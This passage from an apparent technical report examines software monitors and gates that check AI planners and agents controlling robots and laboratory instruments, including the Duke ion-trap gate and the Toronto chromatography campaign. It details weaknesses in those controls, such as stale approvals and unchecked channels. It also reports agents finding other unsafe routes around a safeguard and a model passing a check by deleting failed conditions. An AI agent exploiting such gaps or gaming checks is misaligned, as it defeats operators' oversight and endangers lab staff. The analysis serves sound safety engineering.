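When the robot is moving at full speed, the person covers 0.8 of the 1.3 metres, mostly while the robot is braking. A slower robot takes less time to brake, so one that drops to half speed when someone comes near can keep working at a distance where it would otherwise have to stop.

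At full speed, each extra tenth of a second of sensing delay adds 26 centimetres to the robot's stopping distance. If a language model took 5 seconds to judge each camera image, the robot would need about 14 metres of clear floor to stop. A model that slow could still plan the robot's work, but a faster device would have to decide when to stop it.

### What the robot standards ask

ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, has one part for the robot and another for the complete installation around it. The 2025 edition incorporated guidance on shared workspaces, including the separation formula, that was previously in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066. It also made the reliability requirements for safety functions more explicit. If a robot depends on separation monitoring to protect people, the monitoring is a safety function, so the whole chain from the sensor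 to the brakes has to be reliable enough for the risk.

Designers commonly measure that reliability with ISO 13849, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls. It defines five performance levels, from "a" to "e", similar to the integrity levels used in process plants. Performance level d, a common target for robots, means a rate between one dangerous failure per million hours and one per ten million hours.

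The standard also classifies how the controls respond to faults. In Category 3, often paired with level d, no single fault may disable the safety function, and where feasible the system must detect the fault by the next time someone needs protection. Designers usually achieve this with two channels that can each stop the robot and that check each other. Two undetected faults could still disable the function. The failure rate of the electronics also doesn't show how often a camera system fails to detect a person who is crouching or half hidden, so designers have to establish that separately.

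### Lufthansa Flight 2904

A false block contributed to an accident at Warsaw on 14 September 1993, when Lufthansa Flight 2904, an Airbus A320, landed in heavy rain. Air traffic controllers had warned of sudden changes in the wind, so the crew kept about 20 knots of extra speed, but they did not allow for a tailwind well above the aircraft's limit. The pilot had banked the aircraft to counter a crosswind, so the right wheels touched down first, 770 metres from the start of the runway and at about 170 knots. The left wheels did not come down firmly until nine seconds later.

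Airliners slow down on a runway mainly with spoilers, thrust reversers and wheel brakes. Spoilers are panels that rise from the wings and reduce lift, which puts more of the aircraft's weight on the wheels. Thrust reversers redirect the engines' thrust forward. On this aircraft, an interlock kept the spoilers shut until each main landing gear leg carried at least 6,300 kilograms or the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots. The reversers required weight on both legs, whatever the wheel speed. The wheel brakes had a separate condition, also based on wheel speed, and on the wet runway they began to work only about four seconds after the left wheels touched down.

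The crew could not override the interlock. The aircraft covered about 755 metres in those nine seconds, more than a quarter of the runway. It ran off the end at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres beyond. A pilot and a passenger died.

A rough calculation suggests that the aircraft might just have stopped in time with immediate braking. Between the left wheels' touchdown and the end of the runway, it slowed by about 1.9 metres per second every second. At that rate, it would have needed about 2,000 metres to stop from 170 knots, and 2,030 metres remained when the right wheels first touched. But the investigators gave the crew's decisions as the cause, since the pilots could have abandoned the landing and tried again. They listed the design of the braking systems as a contributing factor.

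The interlock guarded against a real danger. Two years earlier, a thrust reverser had opened in flight on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 over Thailand, killing all 223 people on board. But no interlock can directly observe that an aircraft has landed. Landing has to be inferred from sensor readings, and that inference can be wrong, just as an operator's or an agent's belief can. At Warsaw, the sensors on the landing gear legs were apparently working correctly, but the designers had treated weight on both legs as equivalent to having landed, and the aircraft was on the runway for nine seconds before it met that definition.

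The aircraft also had a radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground and read between 0 and 2 feet throughout the nine seconds. It could not show whether the wheels were touching, so relying on it would have risked releasing the spoilers slightly too early. But an early release at 2 feet would probably mean a hard landing, while one at 10,000 feet could destroy the aircraft. A designer can therefore accept weaker evidence of a landing when the aircraft is near the ground. More generally, the evidence an interlock requires should depend on the harm from a wrong release and the harm from a wrong refusal, both of which can change from moment to moment.

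### Monitors for AI-driven robots

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, built a separation monitor that uses a language model only during design. The model reads ISO 13849 and helps turn its requirements into a formula, which engineers then check. During operation, a small neural network finds people in camera images, and ordinary code measures their distance from the robot and applies the fixed formula. The robot runs at full speed, slows down or stops, depending on which zone a person is in.

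Two identical computers run the network and the code independently, and each monitors the other's signals and power supply. To avoid acting on old images, each keeps only the latest frame. In more than 10,000 cycles across three test scenes, the system took 35 to 40 milliseconds on average to go from image to decision, and 58 milliseconds at worst. This delay adds only about 15 centimetres to the minimum distance in the earlier example. But 10,000 cycles at that pace take only six or seven minutes, so a rare longer delay could easily have gone unseen.

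The researchers also deliberately introduced faults. The system detected a frozen AI processor in 2 milliseconds and a drop in supply voltage in 38 milliseconds. It took 2 seconds to report a failed sensor, because the researchers had set a long threshold to avoid false alarms. A person can walk 3.2 metres in that time. The other computer is supposed to maintain protection during this delay and during the 40 seconds or so that a failed computer may need to restart.

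Duplicate computers protect against a hardware fault in one of them, but much less against a failure to recognize a person, because both run the same kind of neural network and are likely to make the same mistake. Huang and colleagues measured how quickly the system detected people but did not report how often it missed them, which matters at least as much for safety. They also used a more powerful computer to try to recognize unusual objects and behaviour. The average scores were 0.68 for objects and 0.75 for behaviour, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These scores are far too low for a safety function.

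Their formula also seems too optimistic. It multiplies the combined speed of the person and the robot by the system's reaction time, then adds 1.5 times the robot's braking distance. For the full-speed robot in the table and a reaction time of 58 milliseconds, this gives about 0.45 metres. The standard formula gives about 1 metre, even without the allowance for measurement errors, because it includes the distance the person walks while the robot brakes. The researchers describe their system as a path toward Category 3 and performance level d and do not claim certification. The division of labour is still sensible, because engineers have time to find a language model's mistakes at the design stage, and they should look for omissions like this one.

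A monitor for an AI-driven robot also needs a safe way to interrupt the robot. Gill-Lakhowal's *Physical AI Safety* (2026) notes that stopping a physical action midway can create new dangers. An arm that freezes while pouring acid may go on pouring, and a gripper that loses power may drop its load. Gill-Lakhowal recommends that engineers define approved ways to end each action, then test them by withdrawing the robot's permission at random moments and checking whether it ends the action as planned.

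### Machine learning under the EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, explicitly covers safety functions that use machine learning. Manufacturers can assess compliance themselves for most machines, but according to the European Parliament, the regulation requires an outside body to assess six categories. One of these is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches".

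The regulation, as quoted by the compliance firm IBF Solutions, requires the manufacturer's risk assessment to include hazards that could foreseeably arise as such a machine's behaviour evolves after sale. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a legal guide, adds that manufacturers must ensure that the machine logs its safety-related decisions and that people can still intervene. They must also protect safety-critical software and data from accidental or deliberate corruption.

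AI safety components in machines were also due to fall under the high-risk rules of the EU's AI Act, which would have created two overlapping sets of technical requirements. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law in force since 27 July 2026, gives the Machinery Regulation the main role. The European Commission must now add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to that regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

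## Precondition checks for robots planned by language models

A runtime monitor can stop a robot arm before it hits a person, but it does not check whether the robot's steps are in a sensible order. An arm can move slowly and smoothly while it lowers a vial toward a centrifuge whose lid is shut. Language models that plan tasks for robots make mistakes like this, and researchers try to catch them by checking a list of required conditions before each step.

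### Shakey and the triangle table

Precondition checks go back to Shakey, a wheeled robot that the Stanford Research Institute built in the late 1960s. In 1971 Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson described its planning program, STRIPS, which represented every action by its preconditions, the facts that must be true before the action, and its effects, the facts that the action makes true or false. Preconditions therefore work as permissives for one step of a plan. STRIPS built a plan by finding actions whose effects supplied the preconditions of later ones.

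A plan can stop matching the state of the world while a robot carries it out. In 1972 Fikes, Nilsson and Peter Hart introduced the triangle table, which records the facts each step needs and which earlier step, if any, makes each one true. The entries form a triangle because each step can use only the effects of earlier steps. The robot could use the table to check before each step whether the rest of the plan would still succeed.

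Suppose a robot has to move a vial from a rack into a centrifuge in four steps. The simplified table below lists what must be true at each step.

| Next step | What this step needs | What later steps also need |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Open the lid | Lid closed, gripper empty | Vial in rack, slot empty |
| 2. Pick up the vial | Vial in rack, gripper empty | Lid open, slot empty |
| 3. Place the vial in the slot | Vial in gripper, lid open, slot empty | Nothing more |
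| 4. Close the lid | Lid open, gripper empty | Vial in slot (part of the goal) |
| None: task finished | Vial in slot, lid closed | Nothing more |

The middle column lists ordinary preconditions, and the right-hand column lists facts that the remaining steps rely on but will not make true. If a colleague puts another vial in the slot during step 1, the preconditions of step 2 still hold, and a robot that checked only those would pick up a vial it had nowhere to put. A robot that checks both columns finds the problem before it picks up the vial.

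The robot reads the table from the bottom and acts on the first row whose conditions all hold. If the colleague has already put the right vial in the slot, the robot skips to closing the lid. If the vial slips back into the rack during step 2, the robot picks it up again. If the lid falls shut while the robot is holding the vial, no row has all its conditions met, and the robot needs a new plan because it cannot open the lid with a full gripper.

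The reliability of these checks depends on where the facts come from. "Lid open" could come from a switch on the lid, a camera image, or a record that the robot opened it earlier. The table works the same way with all three, but a robot relying on the record would not detect that the lid had since fallen shut.

### How SAGE checks a plan

*SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) applies preconditions to household plans written by language models. The model splits a task into two to five smaller goals and writes a list of steps for each. A verifier, about 250 lines of ordinary code, then tests the steps in order. It keeps a symbolic state that records where the robot has arrived, what it has found, what it is holding, which containers are open and which appliances are on.

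Each type of action has its own rule. To pick something up, the robot must have found an object and be holding nothing. To put something into a container, it must have opened the container. In one example, the plan has the robot pick up a potato before opening the fridge. The verifier rejects the step and returns the reason, and the model rewrites the steps for that goal. When a step passes, the verifier updates the symbolic state with the step's effects and checks the next step. Checking a whole plan takes about 0.008 milliseconds, so it adds almost no delay.

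If a step fails while the robot is working, SAGE keeps the completed steps and has the model rewrite only the remaining steps of the failed goal. The verifier checks this repair, and if it finds a fault, the model revises the repair once. The published procedure then returns the revision without checking it. SAGE can also run the verifier just before each step, which is needed to catch a bad revision.

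### Where SAGE's state comes from

The code updates the verifier's symbolic state only by applying the listed effects of each step, without sensor readings. The state starts with all five entries empty, alongside a list of the objects in view, so a fridge counts as open only if the plan has opened it. After a failure, the code reconstructs the current state by replaying the effects of the completed steps.

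If the fridge door swings shut afterwards, the state still lists it as open, and the verifier would let the robot push a plate into the door. If someone had left the fridge open before the task began, the state would not show this, and the verifier would block the robot from putting anything inside until the plan included an unnecessary "open" step.

The only outside information SAGE gets is the simulator's report of whether it accepted each step, and a rejected step does not count as completed. A physical robot would need sensors to supply that report. But a report that the gripper closed on a mug would not show that the mug slipped out ten seconds later.

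Precondition rules can also be checked against a measured state. In *A Framework for Neurosymbolic Robot Action Planning using Large Language Models* (2023), a robot manipulates a jointed object, and vision software identifies the position of each part and converts it into symbolic facts. A person can turn one of the joints at any time, which forces the robot to replan. The vision software may misread the scene, but it gives the check information that doesn't come from the plan.

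When Bui and colleagues injected one failure into each task, all the methods recovered every time, but SAGE used an average of 1.18 calls to the language model, compared with 2.87 to 3.71 for methods that rewrote the whole remaining plan. SAGE saves calls by treating completed steps as finished, so a robot in a real kitchen would need to check that those steps had not been undone.

### What SAGE's verifier caught

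The researchers ran 38 tasks in AI2-THOR, a simulated home, with plans from four language models. The verifier blocked 206 actions that violated preconditions. To test whether this helped, they measured the share of steps that the simulator accepted, which the verifier had no access to. The share rose by about 11 percentage points for a planner that wrote its whole plan at once. It rose by 2 to 8 points for planners that already reasoned step by step or divided up the task, but these gains were not statistically significant.

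Violated preconditions were a small part of what went wrong. They accounted for 4.5 percent in the one-shot planner's results and 0.27 percent in SAGE's, but the simulator rejected about 40 percent of the one-shot planner's steps and 29 percent of SAGE's. In a harder set of tasks, about half of the steps that one model wrote under SAGE named an object that was not in view, almost the same rate as with the strongest competing planner. Two people judged a sample of 72 results without knowing which planner had produced each one. They rated 53 percent of SAGE's results and 40 percent of the one-shot planner's as successful.

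Bui and colleagues describe the blocked actions as unsafe, but many of the rules only concern the order of steps. Reaching for an object before finding it would usually waste time without hurting anyone. A dangerous step can also satisfy every rule. The only precondition for turning on a stove is that the robot has found it, and none of the five entries records whether a towel is lying on top.

A test on an outside benchmark gave more modest results. It covered 305 household tasks in VirtualHome, another simulator, and used the benchmark's own model of how each action changes the home. The verifier cut redundant steps by 2.7 to 7.4 percentage points. It raised the share of executable plans by almost 4 points for the two smaller models but lowered it by 1.5 points for the largest. It did not change how often plans achieved their goals.

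The study's models had between 3 billion and 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026. A stronger planner would probably put fewer steps in the wrong order, leaving such a verifier fewer mistakes to catch, but it would still need a sensor on the fridge door. Bui and colleagues have not yet tested SAGE on a physical robot.

### Who writes the preconditions

SAGE uses handwritten rules, which take time to write for each new set of actions. It also tests a way to recover the rules automatically from logs of which actions succeeded in which states. This method recovered 14 of 16 rules in the original simulated homes and 13 of 16 in unfamiliar houses. Each missed rule leaves a type of mistake unchecked until somebody notices it.

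The language model can also write the preconditions. In *Hierarchical Planning for Complex Tasks with Knowledge Graph-RAG and Symbolic Verification* (2025), a model drafts an outline of larger steps and the conditions for each one. A separate program tests the outline against these conditions. When the program reports an error, the model may add, change or remove conditions. This lets the model correct a bad condition, but it also lets the model pass the check by deleting a condition that the outline failed.

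Language models often mistranslate instructions even when they have no incentive to distort the meaning. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports a benchmark in which only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of language models' translations from ordinary English into a standard planning language kept the original meaning. These figures come from a single benchmark, and newer models may well do better, but a mistranslated rule is hard to notice because the program that applies it runs without errors.

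### Turning laboratory rules into monitors

Laboratories already have written safety rules, and software can enforce some of them. RABIT, a tool published in 2024 for automated chemistry laboratories, checked robot-arm commands against such rules. One rule allowed an arm to enter a device only when the device's door was open. Someone had to code each rule by hand, and a laboratory's manuals may contain hundreds of rules.

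Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LabGuard*, use a language model for this translation. One of their examples is a rule about hydrochloric acid: "Do not mix with sodium hypochlorite during operations." The two react to release chlorine gas. The model converts the rule into a form with six entries:

- **Type of hazard:** chemical incompatibility
- **Substances:** hydrochloric acid and sodium hypochlorite
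- **Actions covered:** pour, transfer and mix
- **Condition:** the receiving container must not already hold an incompatible substance
- **Severity:** high
- **Response:** block the action

Ordinary code rejects forms with missing or unusable entries and links the remaining forms to prewritten checks. The language model does not run while the robot is working.

Yang and colleagues trained a model to translate rules into conditions for monitors to check, using 812 examples made by rewording 203 rules. They tested it on rules from sources it had not seen in training, such as a different kind of safety manual. With the resulting monitors, 23.8 percent of simulated runs contained an unsafe event, compared with 39.5 percent when the same model translated the rules without the extra training. Both figures are for robots with monitors, so the difference shows the benefit of better translation, not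 of having a monitor. The trained model reproduced the human-written condition exactly for only 23.1 percent of the rules, although a condition worded differently can still be correct.

In a separate test, the researchers replayed 70 unsafe and 30 safe scenarios. The monitors caught 41 of the unsafe ones and raised 7 false alarms. When people filled in the forms, the monitors caught 54 and raised 4 false alarms. The 16 they still missed involved hazards that LabGuard had no check for, such as reactions that give off heat. A perfect translator would therefore have prevented 13 of the 29 misses in the first run, and the other 16 needed new monitoring code.

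LabGuard's checks use a record of each container's contents, volume and temperature. After a pour passes the checks, the software updates the record with the expected result. This record can be exact in a simulator, but few beakers in a real laboratory have sensors that identify their contents, so there it depends on correct labels and on every earlier pour having gone as commanded. If a colleague adds bleach to a beaker without registering it, the rule about hydrochloric acid won't block a pour that mixes the two.

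In a simulated pouring task with a deliberately weak controller, LabGuard's limits on motion helped more than its chemistry rules. The complete system raised the success rate from 10 to 40 percent and cut violations from 2.8 to 0.6 per run. A filter that only limited the robot's joint positions and speeds achieved a 30 percent success rate and 0.9 violations per run.

The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) describes MaCoPlanner, a system from industrial researchers that converts equipment manuals into structured constraints. MaCoPlanner then checks whether a proposed sequence of actions follows the required procedure and causes only permitted changes in the equipment's state.

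### Checking code against an instrument list

Some preconditions concern the equipment's fixed limits, and checking them requires no sensor. *BioProAgent* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the limits of 22 biology instruments, including liquid handlers, heating devices and centrifuges. A language model drafts an experiment and converts it into code, and a rule engine compares every command with the list. In one case, the model's code specified 25,000 g for a centrifuge with a limit of 15,000 g. The engine rejected the code, and the model lowered the speed. In another, the model sealed a plate before transferring liquid into it and had to reverse the two steps.

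Liu and colleagues compared BioProAgent with an agent using ReAct, a common method in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools. They gave the ReAct agent the same rule engine but let it choose when to use it. The agent often did not use the engine at all, and only 21.0 percent of its commands complied with the instrument limits. BioProAgent's controller, a fixed program that determines which stage comes next, makes the check compulsory, and 95.6 percent of BioProAgent's commands complied. When the researchers removed the controller, compliance fell to 4.9 percent.

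The rule engine that corrected BioProAgent's code also scored its compliance, so the score does not count violations of any limit missing from the engine's list. Five models that wrote code directly, with no agent or checker, scored between 97.1 and 99.6 percent by writing simpler code that often had the wrong settings. The best of them got 29.5 percent of the settings right, compared with 61.0 percent for BioProAgent. An agent can avoid breaking limits by attempting less, so a compliance score means little without a measure of whether the experiment would work.

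BioProAgent corrected 90 percent of the errors that the researchers planted in existing code, while the other agents corrected none. One of those agents, a version of ReAct that could not finish until the rule engine approved its code, kept repeating itself and never succeeded. A check can block a bad command, but the agent still needs a workable way to respond to the refusal.

All of these tests were simulated. A command to spin at 15,000 g is within the centrifuge's limit even if the tubes are unbalanced, but an unbalanced rotor at that speed can wreck the machine. The system therefore has to check what is in the centrifuge as well as the list of limits.

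### A vision model that judges the scene

Cameras can supply readings that a laboratory has no dedicated sensor for. *BioProVLA-Agent* (2026) describes a robot with about $800 to $850 of hardware that handles tubes, lids and small instruments. A language model divides a written protocol into steps and lists the conditions that should hold before and after each one. A vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, then judges from a camera image whether those conditions are met. The software retrieves instructions and example images of success and failure for the same operation, which the model uses in making this judgment.

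On a set of labelled images, the best version judged 33 of 39 preconditions and 29 of 36 completion conditions correctly, or 83 percent overall. Without the retrieved examples, the same model scored 73 percent. The weakest of the other models scored 39 percent, worse than random guessing. With only 39 images for preconditions, the true accuracy on them could plausibly be from about 70 to 93 percent.

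An accuracy of 83 percent is low for a check that runs repeatedly. A protocol with 10 steps needs 20 judgments, and if the errors were unrelated, the chance of getting all 20 right would be about 2 percent. The published figures also combine mistakes that delay the work, such as rejecting a correctly placed tube, with mistakes that could cause an accident, such as approving a centrifuge with an open lid.

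This distinction matters more because the system repeats only failed checks. If the vision model judges that a precondition is not met and reordering the steps would not help, it checks the scene again before the robot asks a person for help. Suppose the model makes each kind of mistake 15 percent of the time and its two judgments are independent. The second check cuts false blocks from 15 percent to about 2 percent, but it raises false approvals from 15 percent to about 28 percent, because a scene with an unmet precondition gets two chances to pass. Rechecking approvals as well would avoid this increase but would cause more false blocks.

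The preconditions can also be wrong. When the researchers compared model-written preconditions with a human-written set, the best model scored 0.44, where 1 means nothing was missing or added. A vision model could judge every listed condition correctly and still allow a dangerous step because the list omitted a condition.

The paper's robot trials used real tubes and instruments. They compared ways of controlling the arm and did not measure how many failures the vision checks prevented. Even the best controller put a tube into the centrifuge in only 48 percent of attempts, so a reliable check after each step would have detected many failures.

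### Scoring a motion before the robot makes it

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements, without writing a list of steps that a rule could test. *Pre-VLA* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned checker for these movements. The model proposes a series of five actions, and the checker estimates from the image, the instruction and the robot's position whether the series is good enough to run. If the score is too low, the model proposes another series.

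On a large test set, the checker accepted 2.0 percent of invalid movements and rejected 4.9 percent of valid ones. Because valid movements were much more common, about 28 percent of its rejections were mistakes. In simulated tasks, it raised the average success rate from 30.8 to 37.6 percent. Choosing at random among several proposals gave no consistent improvement, so the gain came from the checker's scores.

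The 2.0 percent figure mostly shows how well the checker reproduces the scores of another neural network, which estimated how much each movement would help the robot complete its task. Those scores, rather than a person or physical measurement, determined which movements were labeled invalid. In a separate sample of 60 failed runs, the checker approved an average of 52 percent of the movements, compared with 84 percent in 60 successful runs. Many movements in the failed runs may have been harmless, but the result shows that a run can fail even when the checker approves most of its movements.

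Pre-VLA also lacks a safe state. If about five proposals in a row fail the check, the robot carries out the one with the best predicted outcome. Pre-VLA also does not check the first 20 time steps of a task. This makes sense for a system meant to complete more tasks in a simulator, where stopping counts as failure. On a physical robot, an interlock should stop the arm when every proposal looks bad.

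Repeated attempts make it more likely that a gate will pass an invalid movement, even if its error rate stays the same. If a gate wrongly passes 2 percent of invalid movements and the robot makes five independent attempts, the chance that at least one passes is almost 10 percent. Dantas and colleagues describe a related result from software agents that handled transactions. A safeguard blocked 94 percent of the agents' unsafe actions, but in most settings they completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes to the goal. Only one study supports this finding, but it is still a reason to limit retries and to call a person after several refusals.

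### Shared mistakes

A learned checker can respond to situations that nobody wrote a rule for, such as a tube leaning in its rack, but its gaps are harder to find than those in handwritten rules, which an engineer can read. The checker may also miss the same problems as the planner, which would be a common-cause failure. This could happen with Pre-VLA, which uses the same camera images as the robot controller it checks and interprets them with a version of WorldVLA, a model from some of the researchers who built that controller.

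Suppose a planner wrongly treats a closed centrifuge lid as open in 20 of 1,000 attempts. A vision checker that misses 15 percent of closed lids would be expected to let 3 of those errors through. But if glare on a transparent lid caused the errors and the checker uses the same images as the planner, the checker might miss 12 of the 20, or 60 percent. A test on randomly chosen images would show a miss rate of only 15 percent. Developers should therefore measure a checker's miss rate on the cases its planner gets wrong. Neither *BioProVLA-Agent* nor Sun and colleagues report this rate.

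A switch on the lid costs very little, and glare does not affect it. Where a simple sensor can measure a precondition, its reading should take priority over both the plan's record and a camera. A vision model is more useful for conditions that have no such sensor, and it is safest when it can block a step but cannot allow one that another check has blocked. A false block would then delay the work, but a mistaken approval could not override the switch.

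## Software gates between AI agents and laboratory instruments

Software can check some conditions from a command alone, such as whether a voltage is within a device's limit. Other conditions depend on what is happening in the laboratory at that moment, such as whether a colleague is using the instrument. In 2026, researchers at Duke University and at the University of Toronto each described a gate between an AI agent and real instruments. The Duke gate works almost entirely from the command, while the Toronto gate also reads the instrument's status.

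### From script to token at Duke

Physicists at Duke use electric fields to hold individual ions (charged atoms) in a vacuum, and manipulate them with lasers. The equipment needs frequent recalibration, and a physicist usually has to write a program, run it, study the result and adjust the next run. In *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026), Wang, Qi and colleagues gave much of this work to an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agent wrote its own control scripts instead of choosing from a fixed set of routines.

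A script written from scratch could set the electronics to almost any value, so the team put a gate between the agent and the control system. The gate contains no language model and is the agent's only connection to the equipment. In one task, the agent had to find the laser frequency that excites a calcium ion, and it began by scanning a wide range with short, strong pulses. A script for this kind of scan goes through four stages.

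The gate first screens the script's syntax without running it. It looks for commands that an experiment should not need, such as those that start other programs on the computer. It also looks for steps that depend on a measurement made during the run, because the next stage cannot check those properly.

The gate then runs the script in a simulator on a separate computer, where software models replace the lasers, voltage sources and switches. The simulator produces a trace, which lists every operation the script would command, in order and with its timing. A trace is much easier to check than a program. For example, if a loop raises a voltage slightly on each pass, the trace lists the voltages it reaches.

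In the third stage, the gate compares each operation in the trace with the limits that operators have set for that device. Suppose the limit for the laser's strength is 80 percent of full scale and the last pulse of the scan is set to 90 percent. The gate rejects the whole script, so the equipment never starts a sequence it would have to abandon partway through.

If every operation passes, the gate issues a token, a digital permit that matches the exact contents of that one call. No call reaches the control system without a valid token, and the gate cancels the token once the call runs. The agent therefore cannot get approval for one script and then run an altered version, or run a script twice on one approval. The token keeps the command from changing between the check and the action, but it does not stop the apparatus from changing in that time.

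Some actions, such as switching off the field that holds the ions, always need a token from a person, because switching it off releases all the ions and the team has to load new ones. If the gate can't reach the simulator, it blocks the script and refers it to a person. This is a reasonable safe state for a calibration, since refusing a new script leaves the equipment as it was.

### No false blocks in 631 scripts

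The team also installed the gate on a second ion-trap control system, at the University of Maryland, and gave it 631 realistic calibration scripts. It approved all of them, so its false-block rate for scripts of this kind is probably below 0.5 percent.

This result partly reflects the scripts' work, which was calibration with every operation fixed before the first measurement. The syntax screen blocks any script that it detects choosing its next pulse based on a measurement, even if every possible pulse would be safe. A laboratory that needed such scripts would have more false blocks.

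When the researchers tried to defeat the gate, it enforced the operators' limits on the devices it covered, but the researchers also found gaps they have not yet closed.

### What a simulated run leaves out

The gate checks only the commands in the current script, not the settings an earlier script left behind. Wang and colleagues consider those settings already covered because the earlier script passed its own review. That reasoning holds for limits on individual settings but not for limits on combinations. Suppose two channels feed the same laser beam, each may supply up to 60 milliwatts, and the optics can withstand 100. A morning script leaves the first channel at 60. An afternoon script sets the second to 60, and its trace doesn't include the first channel. Both scripts pass, and the beam carries 120 milliwatts.

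Operators can add a limit on the combined power, but checking only the afternoon script would still miss the first channel. To catch the problem, the gate would have to read both channels just before issuing the token. Alternatively, every script could begin by setting all channels to known values.

Measurements cause a different problem because the simulator has no ion, so its light detector always reports a count of zero. If a script waits when the count is zero and raises the laser power otherwise, the simulator never runs the branch that raises the power. Simulating every branch soon becomes impractical because 10 measurements with two outcomes each give 1,024 possible paths, and 30 give more than a billion. A limit enforced in the device's driver would apply on every path.

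The paper gives conflicting accounts of how the gate treats devices for which the operators have set no limits. The design description says the gate blocks them and calls a person, but the summary of the gate's boundaries says undeclared channels pass unchecked. Anyone who installs a similar gate should test it with an unlisted device. The team took more care with its most hazardous hardware. The configuration denies every command to a valve that admits oxygen into the vacuum chamber, and the oven that supplies atoms runs from a separate power supply that the agent is not connected to.

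A script can also stay approved after the limits it was checked against change. To save time, the gate stores each approval and gives an identical copy of the script a new token without simulating it again. The stored approval never expires. If operators lower a voltage limit from 8 to 5 volts, a script that passed earlier at 7 volts will still run unless someone deletes its approval. Wang and colleagues leave the deletion to the operator because simulating every script again after each change would take too long. But the gate could keep the trace from the first simulation and compare it with the new limits. This would take very little computing because the trace of an unchanged script would still be valid.

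### Twelve refusals in Toronto

The Toronto agent controlled an instrument that separates the ingredients of a liquid sample and identifies them by mass and the light they absorb. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign to find the best oxidant for making a dye compound. Chemists prepared 28 small wells by hand. The agent then chose a well, had the instrument inject a sample from it, interpreted the result and chose the next well.

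Before the campaign, a researcher approved its goal, the wells, the measurement method, the sample volume and the maximum number of injections. The researcher also had to turn on a separate switch that let the agent act. After that, the agent needed no approval for individual injections. The longest period without a message from the researcher was almost eight and a half hours, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analyzed 16 results.

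The checks run mainly in two places. On the laboratory server, the process that runs the agent's tools compares each request with the switch, the approved limits and the approved method. On the instrument's control computer, a separate service checks whether the instrument is available, whether its queue has room and, again, whether the method is on an approved list. In the main record of the campaign, the checks refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls.

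| Reason for refusal | Number | Where the check ran |
|---|---|---|
| The agent repeated an identical call | 3 | Laboratory server |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 | Laboratory server |
| The campaign already existed | 2 | Laboratory server |
| The researcher had not yet let the agent act | 1 | Laboratory server |
| Another session had reserved the instrument | 2 | Instrument computer |
| The queue of 20 runs was full | 1 | Instrument computer |

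The checks refused 12 calls, or 2.6 percent of the total, but many calls only read or analyzed data, so the percentage is a poor measure of how often the agent attempted something it should not do. Most of the refusals prevented waste or confusion, such as using two injections on one well. All 12 came in the first 52 minutes, so the checks had little or nothing to refuse during the long unattended period. The campaign is therefore weak evidence of how they would perform if an unattended agent went wrong.

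Each refusal came with an explanation, and the agent had instructions to use refusals as information. When the researcher had not yet given it permission to act, the agent posted its request for the researcher in a shared chat. When another session had reserved the instrument, the agent resubmitted the wells one at a time.

Nine of the 12 refusals depended on code in the agent's own process. The model could not alter that code, but a fault in the process could affect both the agent's requests and the checks on them. The service on the instrument computer is more independent and can also read the instrument's current status, which proved useful at the end of the campaign.

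### A colleague at the instrument

Two of the 28 wells, B2 and C4, had given no usable data, probably because a liquid transfer had failed during preparation. After the last injection of the campaign, the researcher asked the agent to queue both again. The agent resubmitted B2, but the service on the instrument computer refused the request because someone was operating the instrument directly through the manufacturer's software. This refusal is not among the 12 in the table because the team had already exported the record used for the table.

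All the information available to the agent supported the request. The researcher had asked for the injection, the well was on the approved list, and the campaign had used 20 of its 30 permitted injections. The person at the instrument had not gone through the agent's system, so they did not appear in the conversation or the campaign record. A more capable model with the same information would have had no better reason to wait.

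The reservation system would probably not have helped either. Programs that share the instrument reserve it before use, and the service had detected the two earlier conflicts from those reservations. But a person can use the manufacturer's software without a reservation. The service could still refuse because the instrument reports that it is busy even when someone starts a run outside the agent's system, so the check did not depend on anyone remembering to record the run.

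A busy signal protects a colleague's measurement but gives less protection to the colleague. If they reach into the sample tray to change a vial after a run finishes, the instrument may report that it is ready, and a job from the agent could start. As with lockout during maintenance, the person needs a control that they can set before reaching in and that nobody else can release.

The gate also had no measurement of what was in the wells. It checked that B2 was a registered sample, which was true whether or not the well held enough liquid. The agent discovered the failed transfers only from the results, after using injections on them. The waste was minor here, but an instrument that could be damaged by drawing air would need a liquid sensor.

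### A limit changed outside the approval process

The limit of 30 injections had not gone through the approval process. The researcher had approved 20 injections, then decided about 20 minutes later that the agent should measure every well, and raised the limit. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so someone wrote the new number directly into the campaign record.

The researcher had the authority to make this change, and the campaign's 20 injections would have been within the original limit anyway. But the gate takes its limit from a record that people can edit without approval, so a mistaken edit or an edit by another program would also change what the gate allows. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

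A simple remedy would be to add a way to amend a campaign, so that people have no reason to edit the record. It would also help to tie each approval to the exact contents of the campaign record, using the exact matching in Duke's tokens. Changing 20 to 30 would then cancel the approval, and the gate would refuse further injections until the researcher approved the new version.

The Toronto team did not test its emergency stop during the campaign. By design, the stop blocks new requests but does not interrupt an injection the instrument has already begun, so it cannot serve as a trip. The checks also do not assess whether an experiment is chemically hazardous. That would require rules about substances and task steps, like those other laboratories have turned into monitors.

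### Motor checks at a synchrotron

A synchrotron accelerates electrons around a ring to produce intense X-rays. At the Advanced Photon Source, a synchrotron in Illinois, Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *APEXA*, built an agent that mainly analyzes X-ray images but can also move motors. Before any motor command goes out, ordinary code checks five things:

- The target position is within the motor's permitted range.
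- The switches at the ends of the motor's travel allow the move.
- The move covers no more than half of the full travel.
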